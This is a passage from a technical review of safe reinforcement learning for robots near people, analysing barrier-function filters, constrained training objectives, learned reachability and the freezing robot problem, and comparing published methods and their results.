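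The proof has a gap because it shows that each rule keeps the quadcopter inside an ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid's shape differs from rule to rule. Suppose x²/4 + y² never increases under rule A, and x² + y²/4 never increases under rule B. Starting from (2, 0), rule B may take the system to (0, 4), and rule A may then take it to (8, 0). Both guarantees hold, yet the system is four times as far from the centre as when it started. A proof for arbitrary switching needs one set that all the rules keep invariant. Tsai and colleagues require the policy to hold each rule for a minimum time, which can help, but their proof does not use this requirement. The task also involved no people. Around people, every rule the policy can choose would have to keep the system safe despite their movements.

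### Safety in the training objective

The methods so far restrict the robot's actions, but others change its training objective instead. An ordinary Lagrangian method uses one multiplier λ for the whole task, which tends to make the robot too cautious in harmless states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier λ(x).

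Let F(x) be the discounted number of future violations from state x. The robot is safe from x at all times exactly when F(x) = 0. A single multiplier tends to oscillate, as described earlier, and using a network to set a multiplier for each state makes this worse. Raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states that may be harmless. When the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the network gets fewer training examples of it and may stop producing the penalty that kept the robot away.

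Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a second penalty that grows with the square of F(x) and responds immediately to violations, so that the policy minimises

−(expected reward) + E[ λ(x)F(x) + (ρ/2)F(x)² ].

They also train the multiplier network to match a target value for each state:

λ_target(x) = max{λ(x) + ρF(x), 0}.

For example, if λ(x) = 3, ρ = 10 and F(x) = 0.2, the target is 5. F(x) is never negative, so the target is never below the current multiplier. As with the zero budget discussed earlier, the multipliers can therefore rise but not fall, except through errors in the network.

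They prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy training settles on is safe and optimal. The proof assumes that the networks represent every function exactly and that reward and violations depend on the policy in a convex way, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Neural network policies do not generally meet the second assumption. Even if they did, the theorem would guarantee safety only at the end of training.

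Another option is to learn the reachability value V from earlier. Without discounting, the value of taking action u in state x is

Q(x, u) = min{h(x), V(x′)}, with V(x) = max over u of Q(x, u),

where x′ is the next state. This equation is a poor basis for learning because it has many wrong solutions. If h never falls below −100, then V = −100 everywhere satisfies it, and an algorithm that started from there would never improve. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use the standard remedy, a discounted update:

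Q(x, u) ← (1 − γ)h(x) + γ min{h(x), V(x′)}.

Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. That solution approaches the true value only as γ approaches 1. For γ < 1 it is never below the true value, because the update mixes in the present margin h(x), which is at least as large as the minimum. Discounting can therefore make an irrecoverable state look safe, as with the filter for spilled sweets, but it cannot make a recoverable state look unsafe.

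In the corridor, the state with a gap of 1.2 m at 2 m/s has a true value of −0.3. At 50 steps per second, the discounted value with γ = 0.99 is about −0.15, which still has the right sign. With γ = 0.97, it is about +0.07, so the robot would treat the state as safe.

Errors in the neural network add to this. If every estimate of Q is within e of the true value, the action with the highest estimate can be worse than the best action by up to 2e. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate may lose this much value at every step, so even a very small error can eventually use up a fixed safety margin. Li and colleagues state that their learned version does not by itself guarantee safety, and they assess it by experiment.

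Their method uses the learned value to decide what the policy should learn in each state. Where the value indicates that the robot can stay safe, the policy learns to seek reward among the actions that look safe. Elsewhere, it learns to minimize the worst future violation. The policy is a *diffusion model*, which can represent several separate groups of good actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, for example, a simpler policy that averages the two would steer into the obstacle. On two simulated speed-limit tasks, the method had the lowest safety cost of the methods compared. But the robot has to learn the value from experience, and nothing prevents violations during that learning.

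### Training with a filter and removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train the robot with both a filter and a modified reward, then deploy it without the filter. They remove the filter because, they say, humanoid robots have little computing power to spare and noisy sensors make a filter unreliable.

During training, the filter applies a barrier condition to a simplified model in which the policy sets the robot's velocity v directly. With one constraint, the quadratic program has an explicit solution. If the proposed velocity satisfies ∇h · v ≥ −κh, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it replaces v with

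v + (−κh − ∇h · v)∇h / ‖∇h‖².

Suppose the robot is 0.2 m from the limit around an obstacle straight ahead, κ is 1 per second, and the policy proposes to move forward at 1 m/s and sideways at 0.5 m/s. The condition allows the robot to approach at up to 0.2 m/s, so the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

Each correction also reduces the policy's reward. The penalty has one part for the shortfall in the barrier condition, here 0.8, and another for the distance between the proposed and corrected velocities, here about 0.92. In a simulated navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum by 100, while reaching the goal earned 1 point and a step at full speed towards it earned 20. The robot therefore had a strong incentive to propose safe velocities.

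They tested the navigation policies in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Trained with | Filter on in test | Filter off in test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy that had trained with only a filter did worse than one that had trained with no protection. It had come to depend on the filter's corrections, and nothing in its reward discouraged it from proposing unsafe velocities. Adding the penalty solved most of this problem, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

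Most of the benefit that remained after the filter was removed seems to come from the penalty. Training with both reached 92.7 per cent and training with the penalty alone reached 91.9 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The filter appeared to help more when training included random disturbances, with 91.7 against 87.6 per cent. The table gives one figure per method, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. The filter clearly helped during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning.

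Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and deployed it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when its commands directed it into them, and it climbed 30 cm steps on which a policy trained without their method stumbled. These demonstrations show that the training carries over to a real robot. But the paper doesn't report the number of trials or the failure rate, and the obstacles were stationary objects, not people.

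The paper's theorem covers the filtered system in the simplified model, not the robot after the filter is removed. It shows that h stays above a bound that can be slightly below zero because the simulation moves in steps. It also assumes that the filtered robot already stays within some bounded region.

There is also less reason to remove this filter than most. The formula takes only a few multiplications, so it needs little computing power. For obstacle avoidance, the robot already uses a camera to locate obstacles, and an error in that measurement can affect the policy as well as the filter. A designer who doubts the filter's measurements could run it without letting it act and count how often it would have intervened. Zero interventions would support removing it in situations like those tested. The designer would need about 3,000 runs without a collision to show by testing alone, with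 95 per cent confidence, that the robot collides in fewer than one run in 1,000.

| Mechanism | Knowledge needed | Safety in training | Safety at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action projection (Cheng and colleagues) | Approximate model, reliable error estimate, valid safe set | Proved with a stated probability | The same, if the filter stays on |
| Implicit safe set algorithm | Exact simulator of robot and people, motion limits | Proved for one critical obstacle at a time | The same, if the safeguard stays on |
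| ATACOM | Robot's equations, people's exact positions and velocities | About 9 collisions in 2 million steps | No collisions in 25 trials, with the mapping on |
| Menu of safe rules (Tsai and colleagues) | Model, rules that share one invariant set | Proved only if the rules share a set | The same |
| State-wise multipliers | Sampled rewards and violations | None | Proved only for convex problems and exact networks |
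| Learned reachability | Sampled values of h | None | Tested, not proved |
| CBF-RL | Simplified model, valid barrier function | Proved for the simplified model, up to a small error | Tested, not proved, once the filter is off |

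## How well did the algorithm built for human-aligned tasks work?

The algorithm for human-aligned tasks trains a policy under safety constraints instead of filtering each action. Zhao and colleagues tested it on the five-car task, where the robot car learned to hold its place in traffic and its violations fell to almost zero. This is a good result for a robot that starts without equations of motion, but it falls short of the paper's definition of safety.

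### Predicting how the robot and the people move

A barrier condition compares the present state with the states that follow, so the algorithm needs predictions. It gets them from a *neural ordinary differential equation* (neural ODE), a neural network F_ψ that estimates how fast each part of the joint state is changing. A numerical solver adds up these rates over a time step:

x̂_{k+1} = x̂_k + ∫ F_ψ(t, x̂, u_k) dt, from t_k to t_{k+1},

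where x̂ is the predicted state and u_k is the robot's action, which stays constant during the step. In the five-car task, the network takes twelve numbers (the ten that describe the cars, the robot's acceleration and the time) and returns ten rates of change. Training adjusts the parameters ψ to reduce the average absolute error between predicted and recorded states.

A neural ODE learns how fast the state changes, so it can predict over step lengths other than the one in its training data. A network that maps each state directly to the next can predict only over that one length.

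Errors accumulate when a model predicts many steps from its own output, so Zhao and colleagues predict only as far as the barrier condition requires. In the car task, that is two steps, or 0.04 seconds, because the condition has relative degree two.

### The barrier condition and the Lyapunov condition

With the simplest choice of functions, the barrier condition for each constraint h is

Φ_1(x_k) = h(x_{k+1}) − (1 − κ_1)h(x_k)

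Φ_2(x_k) = Φ_1(x_{k+1}) − (1 − κ_2)Φ_1(x_k) ≥ 0.

This applies the discrete-time condition twice, so h stays at or above zero if h and Φ_1 both start there. The constants κ_1 and κ_2 must lie between 0 and 1. The 2024 paper omits the upper limit, but the proof fails without it because, with κ_1 = 2, h could drop from 1 to −1 in a single step. Zhao and colleagues added the limit in their 2025 journal article.

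Reaching the goal has its own condition. Let c(x) be the expected distance from the goal after the next step, and let

L(x_k) = E[ Σ γ_c^i c(x_{k+i}) ]

be the expected discounted total of these distances from now on, with discount factor γ_c. Another neural network estimates L. The algorithm requires

E[L(x_{k+1}) − L(x_k)] ≤ −β E[L(x_k)]

for some positive constant β. Here L serves as a *control Lyapunov function*, a quantity that shrinks as the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

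The aim is *stability in mean cost*, which means that the average distance to the goal tends to zero. The definition uses an average because the policy draws each action at random from a bell curve. Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out that this differs from the usual notion of stability. A system can converge to its goal and still make a large detour on the way, even from a nearby start, which matters if someone is standing beside the robot.

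The Lyapunov condition averages over the states the robot visits in the long run. If the distribution of those states has settled, L has the same average before and after a step, so the left-hand side is zero. The inequality can then hold only if L averages zero, which means the robot is already at its goal practically all the time. The averaged condition is therefore no guide to reaching the goal. In practice, the algorithm checks whether L decreases at individual recorded states, which does give the policy a way to improve.

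The policy also cannot achieve exact stability while its actions remain partly random. The underlying learning method, *soft actor-critic* (SAC), maintains a minimum amount of randomness so that the robot keeps exploring. The gap between the cars therefore keeps varying a little, and its average distance from the target stays above zero.

### Training the policy

SAC trains an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. Zhao and colleagues add the two kinds of condition through an *augmented Lagrangian*. Suppose f measures how far the policy falls short of one condition, with f = 0 if it meets the condition. The actor then minimises

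−(expected reward) + λf + (c/2)f²,

with a separate term for each condition. After every few updates, the multiplier λ rises by cf, and the penalty parameter c grows by a fixed factor. The squared term works as it does with the state-wise multipliers described earlier, but here each condition has one multiplier for all states.

An ordinary Lagrangian method also needs a learning rate for λ, and that rate is hard to choose. In the 2025 article's comparison over fifteen random seeds, ordinary multiplier updates led to many more violations than the augmented version.

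### The backup controller

The safety and goal conditions can conflict. If the robot car is too close to the car behind, it may have to speed up to restore a safe distance, even though this takes it away from the target gap in front. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a *backup controller*, another policy trained with the barrier conditions but without the Lyapunov condition.

In the car task, the backup controller takes over when the conflict has led to a safety violation and the robot is close to the fifth car. It can help the robot recover, but it cannot keep the safe set forward invariant because it acts only after a violation. It returns control when the robot has moved away or a time limit expires. If the time limit expires first, the robot may still be in danger.

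The backup controller is also a neural network that learns the barrier conditions the same way as the main policy, so it can violate them too. The published algorithm stores a transition for training only if the main policy chose the action. The training data therefore leave out much of what happens while the backup controller is in control, which is when the robot is most likely to be near its limits.

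### The five-car test

The reward penalised strong acceleration and gave 2 points for every time step in which the gap to the car in front was between 9 and 10 units. Zhao and colleagues ran their method and six others ten times each, with different random seeds. Among the others, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are model-free methods that enforce a cost budget. MBPPO-Lagrangian also enforces a cost budget but learns a model. LAC is model-free and uses a Lyapunov condition.

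*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) presents the remaining method, SAC-RCBF. Like the filter of Cheng and colleagues, it corrects each action with a quadratic program, using a known model and a Gaussian process that estimates the model's errors. It also passes learning signals through the correction, so the policy can account for the filter.

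Zhao and colleagues' method earned the highest reward throughout training. It violated the constraints in early episodes, but violations later fell to almost zero. SAC-RCBF never violated them.

The 2024 paper shows these results only as curves, but the 2025 article gives numbers for a later version of the algorithm, NLBAC, on the same car task. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 200 training episodes.

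| Method | Reward per episode | Safety cost per episode | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLBAC | 185.31 | 0.00 | 2 h 43 min |
| SAC-RCBF | 155.26 | 0.00 | 5 h 30 min |
| LAC | 38.21 | 137.52 | 49 min |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.50 | 233.39 | 6 min |
| CPO | 1.76 | 63.21 | 7 min |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.39 | 140.53 | 7 min |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | −0.22 | 295.46 | 1 h 13 min |

The budget-based methods did badly at both safety and the task, but 200 episodes may be too few for them. CPO could have completed about 5,000 episodes in the time NLBAC needed for 200. The comparison supports the claim that NLBAC learns from fewer episodes, which matters for a real robot. It doesn't show how the other methods would perform after longer training in simulation.

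The comparison with SAC-RCBF is more informative. SAC-RCBF was safer during training, since it never left the safe set, while Zhao and colleagues' method did. But SAC-RCBF started with a good model of how the cars move. In Emam and colleagues' version of the task, the model's only error is that the other cars respond 10 per cent more strongly than it predicts. No such model exists for a pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues' method learned its model from scratch, and the early violations are one drawback of doing so.

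### Does the training enforce the definition?

The paper defines safety as h_i(x_t) ≥ 0 at every time step, but its training problem only requires the barrier condition to hold on average over sampled states. Suppose Φ_2 is 3 at three sampled states and −1 at a fourth. The average is 2, so the policy satisfies the training constraint even though the robot violates the barrier condition at the fourth state.

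Zhao and colleagues correct this in their implementation by applying a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, to −Φ_2 at each state before averaging. The four values become 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25, and the policy fails. Good states can no longer compensate for bad ones, so the average can be zero only if the condition holds at practically every state in the distribution, as with the zero budget discussed earlier. The 2024 paper mentions this step as an implementation trick, while the 2025 article makes it part of the problem statement.

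This makes the constraint much stricter, but it still does not guarantee safety at all times, for three reasons.

The constraint covers only recorded states, which exclude any the robot has never visited. If one recorded state in 10,000 breaks the condition, a random batch of 256 has only a 2.5 per cent chance of including it.

Training also stops before the constraint is exactly satisfied. A shortfall of 0.01 at one state in a batch of 256 adds only 0.00004 to the average, so training does little to correct it unless the multiplier is very large. Once the robot is running, the only check on the main policy's actions is the rule that switches to the backup controller.

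Finally, the algorithm calculates Φ_2 from predicted states. Suppose the prediction errors are small enough that the true Φ_2 never falls below −ε. The earlier induction, applied twice, then gives

h(x_k) ≥ −ε/(κ_1κ_2),

if the robot starts with enough margin. With both constants at 0.1, the possible violation is 100 times ε. In the 2025 version of the car task, the robot's acceleration lies between −3 and 3. Holding the maximum for two steps changes Φ_2 by only about 0.0013, so an error of that size could hide the whole effect of the action. It would also let the cars come up to 0.13 units closer than permitted. A designer who knew ε could add this distance as a margin, but the neural ODE comes with no error bound.

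Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the real motion and the learned model is unknown, and that it could be large in more complex human-aligned tasks. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* similarly notes that safety in such methods depends on the quality of the certificate, the model and the backup controller.

### What scripted drivers can show

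The four "human" drivers follow fixed formulas. The first aims for a speed of 3 − 4 sin(t), which varies between −1 and 7, so it reverses briefly in every cycle. The second and third aim for a speed of 3 and brake when they come within 6.5 units of the car ahead. Their acceleration is

4(3 − v) − 20 × gap.

The braking term is 130 at a gap of just under 6.5 but only 20 at a gap of 1, so these drivers brake less as a collision gets closer, whereas most people would brake harder.

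None of the formulas for the four drivers includes the robot. The first driver acts according to the time, the second reacts to the first, the third to the second, and the fifth to the third. So from the same starting positions, the four cars move the same way whatever the robot does.

The fifth driver's formula also makes the goal easier to achieve safely. This driver brakes when it comes within 13 units of the third car, so if the robot stays 9 to 10 units behind the third car, the fifth is usually at least 3 units behind the robot. The 2025 article requires only 2.5 units. A real driver who ignored the robot car would not reliably leave it that much room.

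The test shows that the method can learn an unfamiliar pattern of motion, including abrupt changes, and keep a robot between moving objects. It doesn't show how well the method would work with people who react to the robot, differ from one another or change their minds. The scripted drivers' next moves depend only on the time and the cars' positions and speeds, while a person's also depend on intentions that the robot cannot observe.

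The neural ODE predicts only one future for each action. Suppose a person is equally likely to step one metre to the left or one metre to the right. Any prediction between the two has the same average absolute error, including the prediction that the person stays in the middle, which will not happen. Handling this case would require the methods for several intentions described earlier.

The 2024 workshop paper was the first to describe the drivers as human. Emam and colleagues had already used a fifth car that reacts to the third, but described it only as a car. The 2025 article keeps the 2024 formulas but no longer mentions human drivers.

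### Earlier and later versions

The 2023 method, the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic, also combined the two kinds of condition, but it needed an approximate model of the robot's surroundings, which it corrected with a Gaussian process. The fourth car in that study set its speed directly, so a limit on distance needed no extra condition on speed. Zhao and colleagues listed three main limitations: the designer had to supply the barrier functions, the method needed a model, and they had tested it only on constraints of relative degree one. The 2024 algorithm removed the last two limitations.

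Replacing the Gaussian process with a neural ODE meant losing the uncertainty estimate. Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, but they estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. The 2023 backup controller used that estimate when it solved a quadratic program for a safe action at each step. The new backup controller no longer solves for a safe action while the robot is running.

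The 2025 article addresses the remaining limitation by learning a barrier certificate from violations. A signal b is 0 in permitted states and negative during a violation, and the certificate is the expected discounted sum of future signals,

H(x_k) = E[ Σ γ^i b(x_{k+i}) ].

H is zero exactly at the states from which the policy stays safe with probability one, provided that violations from any other state always occur within a bounded number of steps. Zhao and colleagues prove that repeated updates expand this safe set until it includes every state from which some policy can stay safe, assuming each update finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. They acknowledge that practical training searches only near the current policy and usually finds a smaller safe set. Because H is zero throughout the safe set, it doesn't show how close the robot is to the edge, and a small error in the network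 can make an unsafe state look safe.

With learned certificates, the average safety cost over the last 50 episodes was 0.51 for a wheeled robot, 0.28 for a simplified quadcopter and 0.09 for a more detailed one. These costs are low but above zero, so violations continued late in training. All the experiments were simulations. Zhao and colleagues list model error as a problem for future work and suggest addressing it with several neural ODEs used together or a model that predicts a probability distribution.

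## Does all-time safety reduce performance?

Many researchers expect all-time safety to reduce performance. A robot that must be safe whatever people do may stop so often that it never finishes its job, and a robot that cannot try unsafe actions may learn too little in training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) answers the concern about learning with a theorem. The concern about stopping is older and harder to dismiss.

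### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe what they call the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a workable path usually exists.

If a robot predicts each person's path separately, its uncertainty about where that person will be grows with every step, until the possible positions fill the room. Better predictions would reduce this uncertainty, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions would not solve the problem. Suppose two people walking side by side take up the middle 1.4 m of a corridor 2.4 m wide, leaving 0.5 m on each side. A robot 0.6 m wide cannot get past, however well it predicts their paths. If both people move 20 cm to one side, the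 gap on the other side becomes 0.7 m and the robot fits, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed leaves out this possibility.

The remedy is to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. Let f_R be the robot's path, f_1 to f_n the paths of the people, and z the observations so far. Trautman's model is

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) × p(f_R | z) × p(f_1 | z) × … × p(f_n | z).

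The predictions on the right are independent of each other, and the factor ψ links them by making close encounters unlikely. For every pair and every time step, ψ contains a term 1 − α exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two, ℓ is roughly the distance at which pedestrians pass each other, and α is just below 1. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 if the two would collide, 0.40 at distance ℓ and 0.99 at three times ℓ. The robot looks for the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path in it. In the corridor, the two people move over in that combination.

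Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. At close to one person per square metre, the full version of the method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full version. In one run, a robot that did not anticipate cooperation hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

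However, the model does not guarantee safety. If a person does not make room, the robot steers around them only after its observations gradually outweigh its expectation that they would. The corridor robot, moving at 2 m/s, needs a gap of 2.6 m to stop before a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s reaches it. If it detects only at 2 m that the person will not yield, it cannot stop in time. A worst-case safety filter would have braked in time, but it would also rule out many of the close passes that cooperation makes possible.

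Better planning can avoid some of this conflict. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians could trap the robot and steers it away from those areas, without assuming that pedestrians will cooperate. *HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot follow people who are already going its way. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, Hu, Siu and Chen (2026) point out that a filter can reject the actions a planner needs to reach its goal, which leaves the robot stuck or oscillating. They build the reachability value into the route search, so the planner discards dangerous states before it commits to a route.

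Filters do not always slow a robot down. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) added a filter to a simple controller that heads straight for its goal, and tested it in 100 simulated pedestrian scenarios at each crowd density. The filtered controller succeeded more often than four planners, with similar path lengths and travel times, and the difference in success rate grew as the crowds got denser. But the filter can relax its constraint when it cannot meet it, so the result does not show that strict invariance has little effect on performance.

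### A theorem about learning behind a filter

Oh and colleagues start from what they call a *safety-critical Markov decision process*. In the notation used here, the robot must

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r(x_t, u_t) ] subject to P(h(x_t) ≥ 0 for every t) = 1.

Let Ω* be the largest controlled-invariant set inside the specified safe set. In each state x of Ω*, an action is safe if every state that could follow it is also in Ω*. A *perfect filter* φ takes the proposed action u and returns the action φ(x, u) that the robot carries out. It has two properties:

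- Whatever the robot proposes, φ(x, u) is a safe action.
- If u is already safe, φ(x, u) = u.

The *filtered process* is the same task with the filter treated as part of the environment. The robot proposes an action u, but the next state and the reward both depend on the filtered action φ(x, u). The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter because it learns from the effects of each proposal, including those the filter changes.

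The theorem has three parts. The robot never leaves Ω* during training, whatever actions its policy selects. An algorithm known to converge in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. An optimal policy for the filtered process, run with the filter on, achieves as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

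The proof of the last part compares two equations for the best achievable future reward, V. (This V measures reward, not the margin of safety.) In the filtered process,

V(x) = max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x′)] },

where x′ is the state that follows φ(x, u). Among safe policies,

V(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] },

where x′ follows u itself. As u runs through all actions, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones. It never produces an unsafe action, by the first property, and it misses no safe action, by the second. The two maxima therefore range over the same options, and the equations are the same. Because γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal.

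The filter's replacement action does not have to be a good one if the robot learns with the filter on. Suppose that coasting is safe and worth 5 in future reward, braking is safe and worth 3, and accelerating is unsafe. The filter replaces accelerating with braking. A robot that trains with the filter learns that proposing to accelerate earns only 3, so it learns to coast. A robot that trained without the filter may have learned to accelerate. If an engineer then adds the filter, it repeatedly replaces accelerating with braking, and the robot earns 3.

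### Compared with which robot?

The theorem compares the filtered robot with the best safe robot, not with one that is free to break the rules. Every safe policy is also available to the unconstrained robot, so its best possible performance is at least as high, and often higher. Oh and colleagues write that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent". This holds for the trade-off they analyse, between learning with a filter and optimising directly under the same safety constraint, but not for the trade-off between stopping for a pedestrian and driving through.

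The theorem does not solve the freezing robot problem either. If a filter must allow for every movement people could make, the best safe policy in a dense crowd may be to stand still. The theorem then guarantees only that the robot can learn to stand still. The theorem also assumes that Ω* contains at least one state, so it does not apply to cases like the half-metre rule with a person who keeps walking towards a braking robot.

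### The experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated two-wheel-drive robot, the Car, on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In Goal, the robot drives to a fixed target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a square wall. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

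They compared two filters that both use a fallback policy and a reachability value learned beforehand by neural networks. The *value-based* filter relies on the learned value and switches to the fallback when that value is too low. The *rollout-based* filter works like model predictive shielding: it accepts a proposed action only if, in simulation, following it with up to 100 steps of the fallback safely brings the robot almost to a standstill. Errors in the learned networks can make this filter too cautious, but they cannot make it accept an unsafe plan as long as the simulation is accurate.

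| Method | Violations during training | Final reward on Goal | Final reward on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | About equal to SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | About equal to SAC | About equal to SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Most on Circle | High | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower, level after longer training | Very low, level with SAC after longer training |

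The filter also sped up learning on Circle, where an unfiltered robot tends to hit the wall when it tries to go fast. It made less difference on Goal, where the direct route is often clear.

These results agree with the theorem, but they provide little evidence about how much safety reduces performance. The SAC robot also had an incentive to stay safe, since an episode ended at the first violation and the robot lost all later reward. The tasks also involve little conflict between safety and reward. The circle lies entirely inside the wall, so following it well does not require crossing the wall.

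The count of zero violations excludes the training of the filter's fallback policy. That training took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as training on the tasks themselves, and there was no filter yet to prevent violations. Violations do no harm in a simulator, but a robot that had to learn its filter around people could endanger them before the filter was ready.

### Where people strain the assumptions

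The proof requires the *largest* controlled-invariant set. Oh and colleagues note that standard numerical methods can compute it only for up to about six continuous state variables, while their robot's observations have 40 or 72. The argument still works for a smaller controlled-invariant set, but then the robot matches only the best policy that stays inside that set. With the squared safety index from earlier, the corridor robot must keep 4.1 m away at full speed, although 1.5 m would be enough, and learning cannot recover the time it loses by keeping the extra distance.

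Every episode must also start in Ω*, which a designer can arrange in a laboratory. In a hospital corridor, however, someone may step out of a doorway one metre in front of a robot moving at 2 m/s. If the robot's model did not include that person, the joint state is now outside Ω*, and even a perfect filter cannot find a safe action.

The assumption least likely to hold around people is that the dynamics never change. Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor in 20 seconds or a detour in 30. At first, someone steps in front of it in the corridor on 10 per cent of trips and delays it by 30 seconds, so the corridor takes 23 seconds on average and is the better choice. Then people learn that the robot always gives way, and they step in front of it on half of its trips. The corridor now takes 35 seconds on average, so the policy of taking it is no longer optimal.

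The robot can remain safe after this change even though its policy is no longer optimal. Ω* depends on which movements are possible, not on how likely they are, so a worst-case filter remains valid as long as people's movements stay within the assumed range.

Adding people's habits and expectations to the joint state would in principle restore fixed dynamics, but the robot can't observe them and they can change within seconds. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) give the example of a robot and a pedestrian approaching a wide doorway from opposite sides. The pedestrian is willing to make more room near the door than in the open. A robot that assumes this willingness is constant misjudges the encounter and becomes too cautious or too aggressive, even if its initial estimate was perfect. They consider this a broader cause of poor navigation than crowding, because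 robots perform badly near people well before a crowd is dense enough to make the robots freeze. Their evidence is a single illustrative case, but the mechanism applies to any policy trained on people who behave the same way throughout.

### What remains with an approximate filter

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) builds on the theorem but learns the filter from data. Zhang, Singh and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover the resulting controller, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

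One neural network learns the reachability value Q(x, u) described earlier. A second network corrects the proposed action. With the sign used here, its training minimises

‖u_exec − u‖² + λ max{δ − Q(x, u_exec), 0},

where u_exec is the corrected action and δ a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that look unsafe. The weight λ grows during training until safety dominates. The task policy learns from reward alone, with the filter in place.

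The formula also covers states in which no action is safe. In these states the penalty is always active, so a large λ pushes the robot towards the action with the least severe predicted violation. If the network minimised the formula exactly, the predicted severity would exceed the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. For a single motor command between −1 and 1 and λ = 100, this bound is 0.04.

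A simple test shows how much the approximation reduces the return. A point on a line must stay between −1 and 1, with an acceleration of at most 1, but its reward is highest at −2 and 2, so safety and reward conflict directly. From starts where safety was possible, FAITH had no violations and a return of −220.6, against −219.4 for the mathematically optimal safe controller. A badly tuned barrier function based on a simplified model earned −187.5 but left the safe set in every run. In this task, staying safe therefore lowered the return by at least 31.9, while learning the filter lowered it by about 1 more. The result depended on tuning, though. With the maximum λ cut to a quarter, only 0.01 per cent of runs stayed safe.

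Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy that did not learn through the filter. Its return on the Circle task was 9.0, compared with 19.2 for the policy that did. It had the same problem as the robot that keeps proposing to accelerate.

They then simulated a humanoid with 29 joints near areas representing the space people occupy. The robot had to walk in both tasks, and in one it also received a push at the start. The table compares FAITH with an unfiltered robot and with the most cautious setting of a barrier function that treats the robot as a moving point. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

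| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simple barrier function | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH lost under 3 per cent of the return and reduced unsafe runs from about 800 to 2. In the push task, it lost 35 per cent of the return because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. The simple barrier function kept almost all of the return in the push task, and its safety rate was less than a percentage point below FAITH's, a difference that chance could explain. FAITH's advantage in that task was that its deepest intrusion was the smallest on average in runs where every method failed. The protected areas never moved, and the measure does not account for how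 hard the robot hits someone. The tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations with boxes in place of people, without failure statistics.

### How interventions feel to the person in control

The filter sometimes corrects a person instead of a learned policy, as it might in a powered wheelchair or remotely operated arm. Performance then includes whether the person still feels in control. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) studied this with 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator.

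The researchers compared two filters that share one learned reachability value V. The *last-resort* filter does nothing until V reaches zero, then takes over steering, throttle and brake. The *human-centred* filter looks for the action closest to the driver's own that keeps V at the next step at or above 70 per cent of its present value. This requirement is the discrete-time barrier condition with η = 0.3. Twenty-nine people drove with each filter and 25 with none. Everyone drove five minutes unassisted, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then five minutes unassisted. The researchers told everyone only that they might receive help in the middle session.

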